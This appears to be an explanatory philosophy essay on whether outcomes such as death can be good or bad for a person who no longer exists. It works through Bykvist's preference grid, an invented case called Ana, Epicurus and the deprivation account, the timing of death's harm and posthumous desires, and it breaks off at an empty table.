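# Evaluating outcomes in which the person whose preferences count no longer exists

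## The problem and an example

Theories of well-being try to state what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually describe this sort of value as what is "good for" someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. One large family of theories ties what is good for a person to her own attitudes. The best known is the desire-fulfilment theory, which in its simplest form holds that people benefit from getting what they want and lose out when they don't. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, treats it as the archetype of subjectivism, the idea that a good life depends on a person's attitudes toward what she gets rather than on the nature of those things. Other theories in the family appeal to what she would want if she knew more, what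 she approves of after thinking it over, or what she does not regret.

All of these theories require someone to hold the attitudes. With careers, marriages or moves abroad, there will be someone afterwards who likes or dislikes how it went. But if a woman dies tonight, tomorrow she will neither approve of the outcome nor regret it, so a theory that defines her good by what she thinks of an outcome after it happens has no attitude to base a judgment on. Calling her indifferent would not help, since indifference is also an attitude.

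A *preference* is a person's comparison of two things, as in "Ana prefers X to Y". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) entry distinguishes it from a judgment about a single item, such as "X is good". The things compared here are *outcomes*, the whole courses of events that a choice or an accident could lead to. Economists tend to think of preferences as comparing bundles of goods, but most philosophers think of them as comparing propositions, which suits this subject better. A person can't consume goods after her death, but while alive she can rank propositions about a world without her, much as people do when they leave instructions for their funerals.

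The *evaluator* is the person whose attitudes determine, on a given account, how good an outcome is for her. An *outcome without the evaluator* is one in which she has ceased to exist, or never existed, at the time when her attitude counts on that account. The same death can therefore be an outcome with or without its evaluator, depending on whether the attitude that counts is the one she has before the death or after it.

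### Bykvist's grid

A table in Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) makes the difficulty easy to see, though he had a different one in mind. He discusses people whose preferences change with the life they lead. In his example, someone is considering marriage. She knows that if she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideals about marriage, find her own wanting, and prefer to be single. She also knows that if she stays single, her standards will be laxer and she will prefer to be married.

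Each row of the table is a standpoint: the attitudes she has if one particular life is the one she actually leads. Each column is a life she judges. A positive number means that she favours the life, a negative number that she disfavours it, and zero that she is neutral. From a given standpoint she prefers one life to another when its number in that row is higher. With the numbers Bykvist gives for a dilemma of this shape, the grid looks like this:

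| Standpoint | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

Comparing numbers across rows, unlike comparing them along a row, requires the further assumption that the attitudes of her two possible selves share a scale. Bykvist sees no problem where one self favours her life and the other disfavours hers. Where both favour their lives, he points out that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He built the grid to show that two natural principles linking attitudes to well-being can contradict each other.

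For simplicity, Bykvist assumes that the attitudes concern lives as wholes and keep the same strength at all times, that the lives last equally long, and that every cell has a number. He says explicitly that the last condition rules out worlds in which the subject doesn't exist, and worlds in which she exists but has no preferences. This is harmless for his purposes, because the philosopher in his other example, who is wondering whether to take a post in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, will exist and have preferences either way.

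### Ana

Ana is 50. Her welfare, meaning how well things have gone for her, has run at 4 a year so far. Three outcomes are possible:

- In L she lives 30 more years, at 5 a year.
- In C she also lives 30 more years, but her values change. Say that she now cares most about her work and her friends, and comes to care about solitude and prayer instead.
- In D she dies painlessly tonight.

Her *lifetime welfare* is how well her life goes for her as a whole. If we simply add up the years, her past contributes 50 × 4 = 200. L adds 30 × 5 = 150, for a total of 350, while D adds nothing and leaves the total at 200. On the deprivation account, death is bad for a person to the extent that it deprives her of good life she would have had, so D is worse for her than L by 150. C has no yearly figure because the theories disagree about how well those years go for her.

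Fitting Ana into a grid means dropping two more of Bykvist's simplifications, since her three lives differ in length and her attitudes change over time. The rows become standpoints in time:

| Standpoint | L | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana today | 8 | −2 | −6 |
| Ana later, in L | 9 | −3 | −7 |
| Ana later, in C | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| Ana later, in D | | | |

All the numbers, including the welfare figures, are invented. One set measures how well a year goes for Ana (5 a year), and the other measures how favorably she regards a whole life (8).

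Ana today and Ana later in L both rank L first and C second. Ana later in C has taken to her new life and ranks C first. D comes last from every standpoint that has numbers. The column for D is nearly full, because Ana can have a view of her own death from any point at which she is alive. The row for D is empty, because in D she no longer exists to rank the outcomes.

Ana does not exist in D, so she cannot be undecided there. This differs from having incomplete preferences, though the two are easy to confuse. Preferences are often incomplete because a person exists but hasn't settled them. She may, for example, be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. Further thought or information sometimes settles the matter, but sometimes nothing does.

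The empty cells cannot be filled with zeros either, because in Bykvist's scheme a zero records a neutral attitude, which a person must hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) entry makes a similar distinction for welfare: only a being that can fare well or badly, and whose goods and evils cancel out, has a welfare level of zero, so a shoe has no welfare level. The difference can change a verdict. Suppose that Ana's later years in L went badly and she came to rate that life at −1. A zero in the cell where D's row meets D's column would then make death better for her than L, whereas a blank there would allow no comparison.

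Carrying today's −6 forward into D's row is a more attractive repair, but the 9, the 8 and the −6 would then no longer come from the same kind of standpoint. The 9 and the 8 would reflect what Ana thinks of L and C while living them, and the −6 what she thought of D beforehand. Bykvist's original rows would in effect carry the −6 forward, since they stand for worlds rather than times, and Ana is alive in D, with opinions, until tonight. The gap in D's row appears only when the rows divide her life into before and after.

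### Whose numbers count

On the present-desire theory, the simplest version of the desire theory, only Ana's current desires matter. These are in the top row, which is complete. L is best for her, C is somewhat bad, and D is worse. Death creates no special difficulty here, but the theory has a different problem. The encyclopedia's entry on well-being illustrates it with an angry adolescent who, after his mother keeps him from a nightclub, wants at that moment to shoot himself. He currently desires an outcome in which he has no later self, and it seems wrong that this desire makes the outcome good for him.

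It is also unclear whether "today" always means this evening or moves forward with Ana. If it moves forward and she ends up in C, she will then rank C first. Bykvist objects that, on actual-preference theories that shift in this way, which life is better for a person depends on which one she leads, so she would have to know what she is going to do before she could work out what she ought to do. Always using the preferences Ana has this evening avoids that problem, but those preferences would then override a later Ana's preferences about her own life, even if her tastes were quite different by then.

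Heathwood gives an example that counts against the top row. Someone wants for years to go skydiving on his 40th birthday, but becomes strongly averse to it as the day approaches. It is then plausibly in his interest not to go, however long he held the old desire. The philosopher R. M. Hare turned the idea that desires count for their own time into a general rule that admits only "now-for-now and then-for-then preferences". Ana's present ratings of the next thirty years are now-for-then, so Hare's rule excludes them. Her later attitudes then determine how well those years go in L and C, but in D she has no attitudes after her death, so the rule gives no basis for evaluating the years that follow it.

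The *informed-desire account* adds a row that the grid does not show. On this view, what is good for Ana is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. In one common version, the numbers come from an *ideal adviser*, a fully informed and rational Ana who considers what she would want for the actual Ana. Her numbers might differ from today's. If she knew vividly what the life of prayer would be like from the inside, she might raise the −2. She might not, because, as Bykvist observes, some desires rest on ideals, and a person who wants to be honest wants this even for a future in which she has stopped caring about honesty. Whatever the adviser thinks of C, she can rate D, because she is hypothetical and Ana's death does not remove her.

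Endorsement and regret both measure how good an outcome is for Ana using that outcome's own row, which records what she thinks in it. *Reflective endorsement*, her considered approval of the life she is leading, gives 9 for L and 8 for C, a narrow win for L if the two numbers share a scale. Regret depends on whether she ranks some other life above the one she has. She does not in L, where 9 is the highest number in the row, or in C, where 8 is higher than 3. The row for D is empty, so neither method has any preferences to use.

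One could avoid choosing among the rows. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes that a person facing such a decision treat herself as a collective of selves with different values. Ana today and Ana later would then each get some weight. But the collective has fewer members in D than in L or C, so one still has to decide how the absence of later selves affects the total.

### Three ways of being absent

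Ana's death at 50 removes the standpoints she would have had later, but not the ones she had before. She had fifty years to form a view of dying at 50, and it may or may not be legitimate for a theory to use that view.

A person who never exists has no row at any time, and there are only other people's views about her. Whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing is a separate question. Bykvist touches on such cases when he considers a child whom a couple could have conceived but did not. If only the preferences of actual people count, none of the child's preferences count in comparing two lives she might have led. The couple may have wishes about those lives, but he insists that a person's well-being must ultimately depend on her own preferences.

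In C, by contrast, nobody is missing and the row is full, though Ana today would hardly recognise the opinions in it. People say after a change like this that someone is "not the same person any more", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry warns against taking the phrase literally. Saying that a woman has become a different person from the one she used to be presupposes that she still exists, and whether she does is a separate question.

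How much a person can change before she ends depends on what people are, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on that. Animalists think that people are human animals and last as long as the animal does. Mindists think that people are minds. Personists think that people are beings capable of self-awareness, and they usually add that a person persists through psychological continuity, a chain in which later beliefs, memories and preferences depend causally on earlier ones. These views can disagree about whether a patient has died. According to the encyclopedia's entry on death, severe dementia can amount to death for a personist but not for a mindist, because the mind survives. If the cerebrum dies but the brainstem does not, the patient is dead for a mindist and alive for an animalist. Ana survives C on all three views if her conversion is gradual and each stage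 grows out of the last. If instead a stranger's memories and values replaced hers overnight, a believer in psychological continuity would say that Ana had ended and that the 8 in her row belonged to someone else, while an animalist would still credit it to Ana. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes the ordinary belief that any future person must be either us or someone else, which rules out the 8 being partly hers. A person's row can also be empty while she still exists. Some philosophers hold that people go on existing after death as corpses, and a corpse has no attitudes to enter in the grid. A patient in a permanent vegetative state has none either, so an animalist can face an empty row while Ana is still alive.

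## Whether death can be bad for the one who dies

Nobody is left in D to fill in the last row of Ana's grid. The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) argued from much the same fact that death is not bad for the person who dies. His opponents defend the *harm thesis*, the claim that death is at least sometimes bad for the one who dies.

### Epicurus's argument

The argument takes up only a few lines of Epicurus's *Letter to Menoeceus*. Good and evil imply awareness, he writes, and death removes all awareness, so "death is nothing to us". While we exist, death has not come, and once it has come, we do not exist. The letter leaves several steps unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on death, in its July 2026 revision, supplies premises that Epicurus probably accepted. Slightly condensed, the argument runs:

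1. Only pleasant and painful experiences are good or bad for a person in themselves.
2. Being dead is not an experience.
3. Anything else is good or bad for her only if it causes her to have things that are good or bad in themselves.
4. Being dead causes her no experiences, because she no longer exists.
5. Whatever is good or bad for her is so either in itself or through what it causes.
6. So being dead is neither good nor bad for her.

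The argument is about being dead, not about the process of dying. Dying can hurt, and Epicurus's premises allow that the pain is bad. But Ana dies painlessly, so if D is bad for her, it must be for some other reason. Her friends' grief is bad for them, but whether D is bad for Ana is a separate question.

Broome (2012) notes in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life* that Epicurus, who wanted to free people from fear, may have meant only that we should not mind dying. A person who cared at each moment only about what was happening to her then would never care about her death. But she could still lose something by dying, much as people can lose money they don't care about.

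Most replies reject either hedonism, the opening premise, or the claim that everything else matters only through what it causes. Against hedonism, Thomas Nagel, in *Death* (1970), describes a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but are polite to his face. He never finds out, yet the betrayal seems bad for him. An Epicurean can answer that, unlike the dead, he could have found out. Cyr, in *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?*, reports a version by John Martin Fischer in which the friends post a guard who would stop anyone from telling the man. He then has no chance of finding out, but the betrayal seems no better for him.

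But he is still alive, and Martha Nussbaum objected that examples with a living victim can't show that someone can be harmed once they no longer exist. Examples set after death don't help much either, because a convinced Epicurean denies that they involve any harm. Cyr, following Fischer, calls this a stalemate, which seems right. Desire theorists have their own reason to reject hedonism, since events can thwart a desire without the person noticing. Some of them conclude that death harms people before it happens, by thwarting desires they have while alive.

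Nagel's most useful example for Ana's case is a brain injury that leaves an intelligent man like a contented infant, with a custodian to satisfy his few remaining desires. Assuming he still exists, he would presumably seem quite happy if we asked him how things were going. Yet most people think something terrible has happened to him. Nagel argues that to see why, we have to consider the man he was and the man he could be now. So even when there is someone to ask after an event, their answer about whether it was bad for them can be wrong.

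The other line of reply accepts Epicurus's hedonism. Nagel observed that things can be good or bad for us by preventing experiences as well as by causing them. An anaesthetic is good for a surgical patient because it prevents pain, whether or not it brings him any pleasure later. Similarly, being unconscious during a celebration he would have enjoyed is bad for him because he misses the pleasure. If that is correct, the premise about causes is false, and death may be bad because of the pleasures it prevents. Broome goes further, arguing that Epicurus's hedonism implies that death normally harms people, since more years of a life that is going well would usually contain more pleasure than pain.

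### What death costs Ana

The deprivation account builds on this reply. Bradley (2020), in *How Bad Is Death?*, suggests that it might count as the "received view" of why death is bad. Its usual basis is a general formula for the value of any event, which Carlson and Johansson (2017), in *Well-Being without Being?*, state in roughly this form:

*value of an event for a person = her lifetime welfare given the event − her lifetime welfare if the event had not happened*

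To find the second figure, we imagine that the event does not happen and that as little else as possible changes. For Ana's death tonight, the formula gives 200 − 350 = −150.

Her past makes no difference to this figure, because the 200 appears in both totals and cancels out. If her first fifty years had been worth −4 a year instead of 4, her total would be −200 with the death and −50 without it, so death would still leave her 150 worse off. Bradley points this out because people often feel that the quality of the life before a death affects how bad the death is.

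Whether dying tonight is bad for Ana depends on how the years ahead would have gone. If each of the next 30 years would have been worth −2, living on would have reduced her total to 200 − 60 = 140, so dying tonight is good for her by 60. If she would instead have had 25 years at 5 followed by five at −3, she would have gained 125 − 15 = 110, so dying tonight is bad for her by 110, although dying at 75 would be better for her than dying at 80.

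Nagel thought that such reversals are rarer than they look. In the later, reprinted text of his essay, he claims that experience itself has positive value, apart from whatever is good or bad in it. If simply having experiences were worth 3 a year to Ana, and the −2 left this out, her bad years would be worth +1 each and she would lose 30 by dying. The Stanford Encyclopedia takes Nagel to mean that this value outweighs any amount of misery, and replies that people sensibly choose unconsciousness over the pain of surgery. But Nagel also allowed that enough particular evils can perhaps outweigh the value of experience, so his view need not imply that every death is bad.

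The calculation does not require anyone to judge the outcome after Ana's death. On a theory that ties her good to her attitudes, the 5 a year comes from the attitudes she would have in L, where she is alive. D contributes only the 200, which is complete by the time she dies, so its row in the grid can stay empty. This method works for any theory that can measure how well each stretch of life goes and add up the results. It does not help a theory that defines the better outcome as the one Ana would rank higher after the event, because that theory still requires her ranking in D. It also does not settle how D compares with C, which depends on what the years of solitude and prayer are worth to her, a value the formula takes as given.

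A person can suffer a loss by having less than she had before, or by having less than she would have had. Death can cause only the second kind of loss, and Broome thinks people confuse the two when they say that death takes everything from a person. Admiral Nelson lost his right arm in the first way at Santa Cruz de Tenerife, because he went on living without it. He did not lose his left arm in that way when he died at Trafalgar, because he no longer existed to be without it. Ana loses the rest of her life, which is a finite amount.

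The size of the loss depends on what would otherwise have happened. *Death's Shadow Lightened* (Rubio 2021) adapts a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan in which a careless driver kills Phillip, who is 20. Nobody knows that Phillip has an aneurysm that would have killed him a week later. If Ana had such an aneurysm, her death tonight would deprive her of a week at 5 a year, or about 0.1. That seems far too little for a death at 50, let alone at 20. Deprivationists can reply that we should compare Phillip's death with a life in which he doesn't die young at all, but Rubio finds no clear best way to justify that comparison. Ana's loss is 150 only because her story stipulates that L is the alternative.

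McMahan also thinks future years should count for less when a person's psychological ties to her later self are weaker. If the last fifteen of Ana's thirty years counted for half for this reason, she would lose 75 + 37.5 = 112.5 by dying. A discount like this matters most for C, in which Ana keeps little of what she cares about now.

### When the harm happens

Epicurus's remark that we and our deaths never coincide suggests another argument, which does not assume hedonism. In the version Cyr takes from Jens Johansson, anything bad for a person is bad for her at some time, but there is no time at which death is bad for the person who dies, so death is not bad for her.

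One could answer that the harm happens at the moment of death. Broome agrees that death causes the harm then, but he distinguishes causing a harm from suffering it. If he drops a banana skin and you slip on it later, he causes your injury when he drops the skin and you suffer it when you fall. Julian Lamont defended the view that the harm happens at death, arguing that people suffer a deprivation as soon as something ensures they will miss out on a good. The Stanford Encyclopedia's counterexample is an infection, which makes someone worse off when she falls ill rather than when she catches it.

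Ben Bradley and Neil Feit hold that death harms a person after she dies, a view known as *subsequentism*. They compare her welfare at a given time with what it would have been then if she had lived. Ana died at 50 but would otherwise have lived to 80, with a welfare of 5 each year. If her welfare after death is 0, she is worse off by 5 each year, or 150 over the thirty years. Her death stops being bad for her at 80, when she would have been dead anyway. Nagel points out that Bach had more of the good of life than Schubert because he lived longer, but nobody thinks Shakespeare has suffered more of the evil of death than Proust, who died three centuries later. Subsequentism can explain this because it limits the harm to the years the person would otherwise have lived.

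Nagel thought that we can say exactly when and where a person lived but can't locate the misfortune of his death in the same way. In a footnote to the reprint, he remarks that Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV, and asks when. William Grey interprets Nagel as saying that the harm occupies a stretch of time with blurred edges, like the onset of baldness. But even a blurred stretch must fall before, during or after death, so on Grey's reading Nagel still has to say which. Grey chooses the time after death, which again requires Ana to have some level of welfare when she is dead.

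The remaining option is to deny that a harm needs a date, a view Johansson calls *atemporalism*. Broome illustrates it with a book whose publisher cuts the six-thousand-word final chapter. The book is six thousand words shorter than it would have been, but no remaining page has lost a word. Similarly, Ana's life contains 150 less welfare than it would have, though no year she lives goes any worse. Even if all goods and evils have dates, harm is a comparison between lives, and that comparison need not be year by year.

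Bradley objects that this separates death from other harms. Illnesses and injuries are bad because they make people worse off at particular times. If death is bad for a different kind of reason, it is hard to see how we could compare a death with an injury. Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, replies that illnesses and injuries, too, are bad only because they lower lifetime welfare. A broken leg that lowers Ana's lifetime welfare by 2 and a death that lowers it by 150 then differ only in how much they harm her. Bramble accepts the strange consequence that a short, mild headache is not bad if it makes no difference to how well a person's life goes as a whole. But this comes from his view of lifetime welfare. If we instead add up the welfare in each year, as with Ana, even a mild headache lowers the total a little.

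In *Permanent Value*, Frugé raises a different worry about the total itself. Suppose that things can have value for a person only at particular times, and only while she is alive. Then once Ana is dead, even her first fifty years have no value for her, and the 200 is gone as well. Frugé compares lifetime welfare to savings, which can outlast the banknotes that someone deposited but disappear if the bank fails. He argues that lifetime welfare is not lost at death because people go on existing, and he tentatively suggests that they do so as abstract objects. An atemporalist can avoid such a large commitment by treating the 200 as a fact about Ana's whole life instead of a balance that she holds on some date.

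### Whether the dead have a welfare level

Subsequentism requires that the dead have a welfare of zero. Without that figure, we can't calculate how bad Ana's death is for her at 60. Bradley defends assigning the dead zero welfare in his book *Well-Being and Death*, and Luper (2009) examines his argument in detail in a review of the same title.

Bradley imagines Greg, who has a normal capacity for good and bad things but never receives any, and Marsha, who has lacked that capacity from birth. He thinks that both have a welfare of zero, and that if Marsha does, a dead person could too. Luper agrees about Greg but not about Marsha. He points out that the number 5, which has no molecules in motion, has no temperature rather than a temperature of zero. On his view, something has a welfare level at a time only if it has the capacity to receive goods or evils at that time. A sleeper has this capacity,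 while shoes and corpses don't.

Bradley accepts that shoes have no welfare level, but he suggests that dead people are different because they have a positive or negative level at some time in some possible course of events, which a shoe could never have. Luper replies that people also have temperatures at some times, yet nobody infers that they have one before they exist or after they have been annihilated.

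Bradley's other argument concerns Kris, who is about to be hit by an anvil that will either kill him at once or put him in a coma for ten years and then kill him. It makes sense for Kris not to care which, and Bradley infers that the ten years have the same value for him in both cases, so he must have a welfare level while dead. Luper accepts that the value is the same, because Kris receives no goods or evils in those years either way, so they sum to zero. But a shoe's goods and evils also sum to zero, and a shoe has no welfare level, so a period of time can be worth nothing to someone who has no welfare level during it. McClure needs only a zero value of this kind in *Death and Prudential Deprivation*. He assigns zero to the future in which a person is dead, so death is bad for her if any available future has a positive value.

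Feit argues that people who no longer exist have zero welfare. It is not the case that Michael Jackson is now pleased, nor that he is in pain. If hedonism is true, Feit says, these two facts entail that Jackson's welfare is now zero. He extends this to people who never come to exist, which raises the separate question of whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. Carlson and Johansson reply that the entailment may hold only for someone who exists, which is the point in dispute. A similar inference fails for wealth. Jackson has neither assets nor debts today, but he doesn't have zero wealth, which would make him poorer than most Americans and richer than some. The reasoning also fails on theories that count a life without friends or knowledge as a bad one. It would imply that a person who doesn't exist is badly off, because it is not the case that she has friends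 or knowledge.

Bramble's objection concerns averages. Rip has an excellent childhood and an excellent adulthood, separated by a very long period of unconsciousness. Suppose he has 40 conscious years at a welfare level of 5 and 400 unconscious years. If the unconscious years count as zeros, his average is 200 ÷ 440, or about 0.45, which seems absurdly low for someone who did so well whenever he was awake. Bramble concludes that Rip has no welfare level while unconscious, just as turning a radio all the way down leaves no sound rather than a sound of zero volume. This is more radical than Luper's view, because Rip is alive and might wake up.

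The case that the dead have no level looks stronger, but the choice between the two views matters less than the long dispute suggests. The table compares them for Ana's death tonight. In L, her lifetime total would be 350 and her average about 4.4 a year.

| | The dead have a welfare of 0 | The dead have no welfare level |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime total in D | 200 | 200 |
| Cost of death, by totals | 150 | 150 |
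| Average per year in D | 2.5, counting to age 80 | 4, counting to age 50 |
| How much worse off Ana is at 60 | 5 | no figure |

Counting Ana's thirty dead years as zeros doesn't change her total, but it does change her average, and it can change whether her death counts as bad. Suppose her remaining years would have been at level 3, which is good but not as good as before. If she had lived on, her average would have been 290 ÷ 80, or about 3.6. That is below the 4 she has if the dead years don't count, and above the 2.5 she has if they do. Anyone who thinks that the dead have no level and judges lives by their averages must therefore say that dying is better for Ana than living thirty more good years. Epicurus might have accepted this, since he compared the wise person's attitude to time with choosing the most pleasant food over the largest portion. Most people would take it as a reason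 not to judge lives by their averages.

When the harm occurs also depends on whether the dead have a level of welfare. If they have none, Ana cannot be worse off at 60 than she would have been, although her death does make that year worth 5 less to her in Luper's sense. Likewise, saying that someone in agony would be "better off dead" can then mean only that her life as a whole would go better if it ended now, not that she would have a higher level of welfare next year.

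Even if Bradley and Feit are right that a dead person's welfare level is zero, a welfare level isn't an attitude, so it can't fill the blank cells in Ana's grid.

### Losses that seem harmless

The deprivation account relies on the idea that something can harm people by making their lives less good than they would have been. But nearly everyone's life is less good than it could have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia's examples include not being a genius and not receiving a winning lottery ticket because the person about to hand it over had a stroke and died. In a case that Rubio adapts from Kai Draper, Alice gets a snack on a plane but doesn't get a magic lamp with a genie inside. A genie would have improved her life enormously, but it would be silly to say that getting only a snack was a disaster for her.

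Draper rules such cases out by counting only the loss of goods that the person could reasonably expect. Nagel wondered how possible a good must be before missing it is a misfortune, and whether death at the end of a normal lifespan counts as one. Keats died at 25 and Tolstoy at 82, and we usually think of only Keats's death as tragic. Nagel was inclined to think that a loss is no smaller for being normal and unavoidable. Bradley accepts that missing the lamp is bad for Alice but thinks that not everything bad for us is worth being upset about. Ana's thirty years easily pass Draper's test, since a healthy woman of 50 can expect to live about that much longer.

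Rubio therefore uses losses that people can reasonably expect to avoid. An epidemic kills everyone in a remote village, where life is of middling quality and no outsider will ever miss the inhabitants. Elsewhere, card players have a 90 percent chance of winning millions from a flaw in a casino's game, but the casino gets lucky and they go on to live middling lives. Rubio stipulates, without giving numbers, that the two events deprive people of the same amount in total. The epidemic still seems much worse, and if we could prevent only one of these events, we would prevent the epidemic. Similarly, if Ana missed a windfall that would have raised each of her next thirty years from 5 to 10, she would lose 150, the same amount she would lose by dying tonight, but hardly anyone would think the two losses equally bad.

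A deprivationist could answer that how urgently we should help people depends on how much they end up with as well as how much they lose. Ana has a lifetime total of 350 if she misses the windfall and 200 if she dies. The villagers likewise end up with much shorter lives than the card players. This might explain why we would save the village first, but it gives Ana no reason of her own to dread death more than missing the windfall. Rubio is asking for a harm that would justify death's special place in our emotions and moral thinking, and on the deprivation account death differs from other missed opportunities only in degree. His cases are consistent with Ana losing 150 by dying, so they don't refute the modest claim that death is sometimes bad for the person who dies.

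Some philosophers think death harms people in ways beyond depriving them of future goods. *Death's Distinctive Harm* argues that death restricts a person's autonomy, and that she suffers this restriction before she dies, even when ending her life is rational. David Benatar holds that annihilation is also bad in itself. McClure tests Benatar's claim by imagining someone who dies for an instant and then carries on with a good life. If annihilation were bad in itself, this would be a serious misfortune even though she missed nothing. McClure finds that hard to believe, and so may anyone who wouldn't worry much about dying for an instant.

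### The years before birth

Lucretius, a Roman follower of Epicurus, argued that the time after our death is just like the eternity before our birth. Nobody finds it terrible that she didn't exist before she was born, so there should be nothing terrible about not existing after death either.

The argument is particularly awkward for an account that adds up the value of a whole life, because the total doesn't depend on whether extra years come at the beginning or the end. If Ana had been born thirty years earlier, had lived those extra years at 4 and still died tonight, her total would have been 320 instead of 200. If death deprives her of 150, then by the same arithmetic her late birth has deprived her of 120.

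Nagel replied that Ana could not have been born much earlier, since anyone born at a very different time would have been someone else. On his view, her death deprives her of years she could have had, but the timing of her birth does not. One objection is that a person who grew from an embryo frozen for decades could apparently have started life sooner. Nagel came to doubt his reply because of a similar case that Robert Nozick imagined, in which people grow from spores that could have hatched thousands of years earlier. Nagel thought these people might regret having missed those years, but their regret would not feel like their attitude to death.

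Frederik Kaufman tries to save the reply by distinguishing a person in a thin sense, meaning whatever she fundamentally is, from a person in a thick sense, with her particular memories and character. An earlier birth would have produced a different thick person, whereas a longer life extends the one who already exists. Cyr doubts that only thick persons matter, because a child who gets a poor education has missed out on something even though a good education would have given her a quite different character.

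Parfit answers that we prefer good things to lie ahead of us and bad things to be behind us. Given this bias, it makes sense to mind an early death more than a late birth, since only death deprives us of future goods. Anthony Brueckner and Fischer illustrate the bias with a patient in a drug trial who wakes up in hospital, not knowing whether he had an hour of intense pleasure yesterday and has forgotten it, or will have one tomorrow. He hopes it will be tomorrow. They later added that this preference is rational as well as common. Parfit was less attached to it, and thought we might face death more calmly if we could take as much comfort in past pleasures as in future ones.

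The Stanford Encyclopedia points to another difference, which is that people can continue their projects only into the future. But it also notes that someone fated to die tomorrow would probably prefer a thousand glorious years behind her to fifty. So people aren't indifferent to a longer past, even if they care more about a longer future.

The bias towards the future explains why Ana minds losing 150 to an early death more than losing 120 to a late birth, but it doesn't cancel the loss of the 120. A deprivationist can accept that late birth is a real loss, as Fred Feldman recommends, or count only the losses that lie ahead, as Brueckner and Fischer in effect do. But losses lie ahead only from a particular point in a life, in this case Ana's position this evening. Counting only future losses to answer Lucretius therefore requires choosing a row of the grid, a choice that comparing lifetime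 totals had made unnecessary.

### Bad for a life, or for the person

In *Death as a fact of life*, Sušnik (2020) defends Epicurus while accepting all of Ana's arithmetic. He argues that an early death can be bad for a person's life without being bad for her, a distinction he takes from Shelly Kagan. A life is a sequence of events or facts, while a person is a body and a mind, and nothing can benefit or harm her without changing one or the other. Sušnik's example is Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever. If the gods also made him love doing it, his life would still be pointless and monotonous, but Sisyphus himself would be doing well. Similarly, dying at 50 makes Ana's life 150 worse, but being dead doesn't affect Ana herself.

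Sušnik describes the better life as the more "choiceworthy" one, so even on his view Ana has reason to choose L over D if the choice is hers. It's then unclear how much it should comfort her that D would be worse only for her life. Sušnik also accepts that a fatal disease without symptoms harms someone who dies of it painlessly in her sleep, because it changes her body. But that change seems bad only because it takes away years of her life. If losing those years isn't bad for her, it's hard to see why the disease is.

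His strongest support is the principle that nothing can be good or bad for a person unless it changes her body or mind. Hedonists can accept this principle, since pleasures and pains are states of mind, but many desire theorists reject it. They hold that if a father wants his daughter to be happy, and she is, he is better off because he has got what he wanted, even if he never hears any news of her and his body and mind are unchanged.

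## Desires about a world one will not see

A father who wants his daughter to be happy may die before she is. Whether her happiness can still make him better off depends partly on what he wanted and partly on whether people can benefit from getting what they wanted after they have stopped wanting it.

A desire can be about a time other than the time at which someone has it. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, describes the standard view, on which a desire is satisfied if the proposition it is about is true and frustrated otherwise. In Shaw's example, Tom wants the David Bowie song *Heroes* played at Alice's funeral. Tom has the desire now, but whether it is satisfied depends on whether the song is played at the funeral. The same is true if the funeral is Tom's own.

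Ana's rating of D works the same way. Similarly, a belief she holds this evening could be about the year 2100 and turn out true even if she no longer exists by then.

People often care a great deal about what will happen after they die. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we value would matter less to us if we lost confidence that humanity would outlive us. He takes this as a sign that we value more than experiences. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, replies that our distress at human extinction might just be sympathy with the last generation, who would have terrible experiences. On either explanation, people care about events they expect to miss.

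In another sense, satisfaction does require the person to still exist. Shaw points out that eating satisfies hunger by bringing it to its normal end, whereas a pill that erased the appetite would not satisfy it. Nothing that happens after Ana's death can satisfy her in this way, because she has no desires left to bring to an end. But desire theories of welfare don't usually rely on this sense. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, explains that by satisfaction he means only that what a person wants comes about, whatever she feels.

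### What death does to four desires

In his essay on the Makropulos case, Bernard Williams distinguished desires that assume one will be alive from desires that don't. A woman who wants to die may still want food and clothes for as long as she lives. Gorman (2016) gives the example of wanting to go on wearing youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties. These *conditional desires* give nobody a reason to stay alive, but *categorical desires* do. A father who wants his daughter to have a good start in life has a reason to live, because he can then help her get it.

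The usual examples of categorical desires are projects, such as fighting for justice or finishing a book. But Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, notes Connie Rosati's point that people can want the same thing either categorically or conditionally. One writer may want to live so that she can finish her book, while another may want to finish hers only if she will be alive anyway. Some desires don't fit neatly into either category. Tom's wish for a song at his funeral doesn't assume that he will be alive, but it hardly gives him a reason to go on living.

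Derek Parfit drew a different distinction, between desires that are "implicitly conditional on their own persistence" and desires that are not. One of his examples is wanting to swim when the moon rises. If the swimmer no longer feels like it by then, there is no point in her going. Shaw discusses a similar case in which Tom is hungry but loses his appetite. He doesn't seem to satisfy his earlier desire if he eats anyway to avoid offending his host, or to frustrate it if he goes to bed without eating. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley conclude that such a desire is cancelled, like a bet that is off because its condition was never met. Shaw thinks we don't need this extra category. An appetite that has already gone can't later come to its normal end, which explains why we won't call it satisfied.

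Ideals are the standard example of desires that aren't conditional on their own persistence. Someone who believes in keeping confidences usually wants to go on keeping them even if she stops caring about it.

Suppose Ana has four desires tonight. She wants to wear bright clothes if she reaches 75, even if by then she would rather not. She wants to finish her book, whether or not she stays interested in it, and this is one of her reasons for living. She wants to swim at moonrise next summer if she still feels like it. And she wants her friends' letters to stay private for good, whether or not she goes on caring. Assume she loses all four desires in C, the life in which her values change.

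| What Ana wants tonight | In C | In D |
|---|---|---|
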